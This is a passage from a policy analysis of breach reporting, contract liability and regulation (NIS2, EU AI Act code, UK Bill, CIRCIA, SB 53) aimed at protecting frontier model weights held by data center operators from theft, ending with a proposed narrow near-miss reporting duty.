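How soon an operator must report a breach depends on how the notice requirement is worded. If the deadline is counted only from when the operator confirms a breach, the operator can investigate for weeks before the countdown begins. Copying a large model can take only a few hours, so even notice within 24 hours would usually come too late to stop the theft, but it could still give the owner time to replace keys and check its other sites.

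Published contracts protect customers least on liability. The 2025 version of Amazon's standard AWS customer agreement excluded liability for the value of a customer's content and generally capped other damages at what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A small developer that paid $2 million a year could therefore recover at most $2 million, however much its model had cost to train. Large customers negotiate their own terms, and standard terms can also contain useful commitments, such as AWS's promise about its Nitro servers.

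It is hard to see how any host could accept full liability for the theft of a frontier model. The host would in effect be insuring an asset worth billions of dollars, and it would charge for that. Damages also can't retrieve a stolen copy. A liability cap well above a year's fees but below the value of the model could still give the host a reason to spend more on security.

The break-ins at Microsoft's resellers showed that a contract doesn't guarantee compliance either. Access limits are more useful when the owner can enforce them technically than when they exist only in a contract.

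### The law in December 2026

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't, such as the Cloudflare intruder's failed attempts to log in to a console server in São Paulo. No one has yet confirmed the theft of a closed model, so near misses may be the best available evidence of who is trying to steal weights and how.

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Must they report a near miss? |
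|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Data centers, cloud providers and MSPs | No, but an incident can count before it does harm |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Developers of the most capable models | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament | Data centers, cloud providers and MSPs | Yes, if the possible impact was significant |
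| US incident reporting law (CIRCIA) | Final rule under White House review | Companies in critical infrastructure sectors | Not under the 2024 proposal |
| US defense authorization act for 2026 | Law, but works through contracts | Companies that develop or host AI for the Defense Department | The act sets no near-miss rule for them |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | No |

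In the European Union, the 2022 NIS2 directive requires medium and large data center companies, cloud providers and managed service providers to manage security risks, including those from their own suppliers. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident can be significant if it is *capable* of causing severe disruption or considerable damage to others, so an operator can't wait to see whether harm follows. Reporting is voluntary for near misses, which the directive defines as events that were prevented or never took effect. Training models doesn't by itself bring a company under the directive, but also selling cloud services may.

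The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The code also calls for background checks on contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights. This requirement would bind outside operators only if the developer put it into their contracts.

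The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill goes furthest in binding outside operators directly. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, it would extend regulation to medium and large data centers, overseen by the communications regulator Ofcom, and to medium and large managed service providers (MSPs), overseen by the Information Commission. One reason the summary gives, which applies equally to AI clusters, is that MSPs have "unprecedented access to their customers' systems." Rules dating from 2018 already cover cloud providers.

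Those older rules don't fit the theft of weights well. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's guide, notes that operators of essential services currently have to report only incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of the service, and a thief can copy files without interrupting it. Under the Bill, a data center would have to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on the operation or security of its systems, according to the UK government. That would very likely cover an intruder who reached a checkpoint store but copied nothing. Inside Privacy's *Five major changes to the regulation of cybersecurity in the UK* warns that the thresholds differ between types of provider, so an MSP and a data center may disagree about whether the same event must be reported.

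Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would then have to identify and notify the customers likely to have been harmed. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) places this step after the full report, so a model's owner could hear several days after the operator found the intruder. An owner that wants to know sooner still needs a contract that requires earlier notice. It would also help to agree in advance how the operator will send genuine warnings, since a message telling customers to change their passwords looks a lot like a scam.

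The government has kept adding to the Bill. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes late amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology providers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports another amendment, from October 19, meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. The details of that amendment depend on later rules.

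None of this binds operators yet. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Bill returns to the Lords on December 7. Even after it becomes law, the duties of data centers and MSPs won't take effect until ministers hold a consultation and write further regulations. Those duties will be fairly general. According to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, the Bill requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and a code of practice will explain what that means.

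**The United States.** Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies still have no duty under it. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on October 1, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule would give companies 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

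CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most larger companies in the critical infrastructure sectors, probably including the big cloud providers. These companies would have to report unauthorized access to their systems that came through a compromised cloud provider, MSP or data host, but not failed attempts. CISA has not released the final text, which may differ. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, also from Wiley, lists the rule's scope and the types of incident it covers among the points still in dispute.

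Other federal duties apply only to companies that do business with the government. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that rules nearing completion would require contractors to follow NIST standards and report breaches within 72 hours. The rules would apply to contractors that handle sensitive government information, which doesn't normally include a private company's model.

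Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering theft, tampering and risks from staff, and to put them into its contracts. The section covers trained models' weights and applies to companies that host AI as well as those that develop it. It would not affect a cluster that does no defense work. Section 1543, according to the American Security Project, requires only a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems.

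The same think tank found no federal rule requiring background checks or clearances for people with access to AI data centers. Federal systems in commercial clouds must meet physical security requirements, but those requirements don't cover private training clusters. A US data center company can therefore largely decide for itself how carefully to vet the technicians who open its servers.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. Frontier developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers would probably not have to report a spy who copied a model and ran it privately.

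SB 53 therefore only partly addresses the lack of reporting duties for AI companies that IAPS criticized. It apparently still would not require a company to report a breach like OpenAI's in 2023, which hurt no one and went unreported.

**The company that has to report an incident may lack the information it needs.** California's SB 53 and the European code put the duty on developers, but a host would often see an intrusion first. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer whose host doesn't tell it has nothing to report. NIS2 and the UK Bill put the duty on the operator, which may not know which of its customers' files are weights. The contract therefore has to require the developer and the operator to share what each needs to report, and a developer with several layers of suppliers needs such terms at every layer.

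Singapore has chosen licensing instead. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's parliament passed a bill in October 2026 that will require licenses for about two-thirds of its 70 data centers. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. Licensing lets a regulator influence operators before an incident, whereas most of the reporting rules above apply only after one. But there is no sign that the bill, which also covers resilience and energy efficiency, was written with model weights in mind.

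### Should AI data centers have their own standard?

The best argument for a dedicated standard is that an operator doesn't bear most of the harm from a theft. If a rival state copies a leading model, the theft harms the developer, its competitors and national security, while the operator may lose one customer. IAPS argues that private companies will therefore spend too little on protection. It interviewed or otherwise consulted 21 experts, and proposed a standard that starts with current best practice and works up to protection against capable states.

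Such a standard would also help buyers compare operators, since a developer choosing between two hosts may now see the same two certificates from both. Governments could require the standard when they buy computing or approve exports of AI chips, and good operators could use it to prove their quality to customers, investors and insurers. Setting it soon would save operators money, because shielding and separate networks cost less to build in than to add later.

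IAPS also wants companies to share near misses with governments and suggests applying CIRCIA to AI data centers. Governments could then warn other operators about an attacker and pass on declassified intelligence. Such sharing seems especially valuable for private clusters, which few outsiders watch.

Two advocacy reports go further and recommend that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure. *The Invisible Backbone*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies a CISA test of whether the sector forms a coherent whole, whether disrupting it would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave its risks unmanaged, and whether coordination would help. ARI concludes that AI qualifies and wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements. The American Security Project would make AI data centers a sector of their own. It notes that they now fall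 under several sectors overseen by different agencies.

Designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure is a less obvious remedy for theft than for outages. The test for designation concerns incapacity and disruption, and much of the American Security Project's report covers power cuts, drone strikes and water supplies. A government program based on these concerns might do much to improve backup power but little to protect model weights. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) adds that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

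The main argument against new mandates is that companies already have too many. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's blog post, describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Many commenters on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope and less work, according to Mascellino. During an attack, the people writing these reports may also be the ones trying to remove the intruder. Even the American Security Project, which wants new federal requirements, complains that overlapping rules slow construction and concentrate the market in fewer companies. That concentration also harms security, because one provider's failure then affects more models.

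A mandatory standard could also become outdated. Guo and Tomlinson observe that companies often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them. An operator busy documenting older controls may neglect to secure its newer chips. Operators could also document compliance without making the required changes. After the Snowden leaks, for example, the NSA reported more progress on its reforms than its auditors could find.

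Cost is a weaker objection, at least to rules on the British model. The UK government estimates that its Bill will cost less than £150 million a year across all the sectors it covers, but that estimate is for general duties. Protection against attacks by states would cost far more.

If a rule on near-miss reporting covered every failed login, a large cloud company would have to file huge numbers of reports, and the important ones would be hard to find. The rule could instead tie its threshold to the asset, requiring an operator to report any unauthorized access to a system that stores a frontier model's weights or can start programs beside them, even if nothing was taken. There are few such systems, so there should be few reports.

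Combining an overlay on SP 800-53 with that narrow reporting duty looks better than writing a new standard or keeping the present arrangements. Operators could keep their existing audits and send one report to CISA and the model's owner at the same time. The duty would have to fall on the company running the machines, because California's law already covers developers but doesn't apply to a theft that hurts nobody. Neither measure would settle who vets the staff or inspects the building, work that NIST has postponed.
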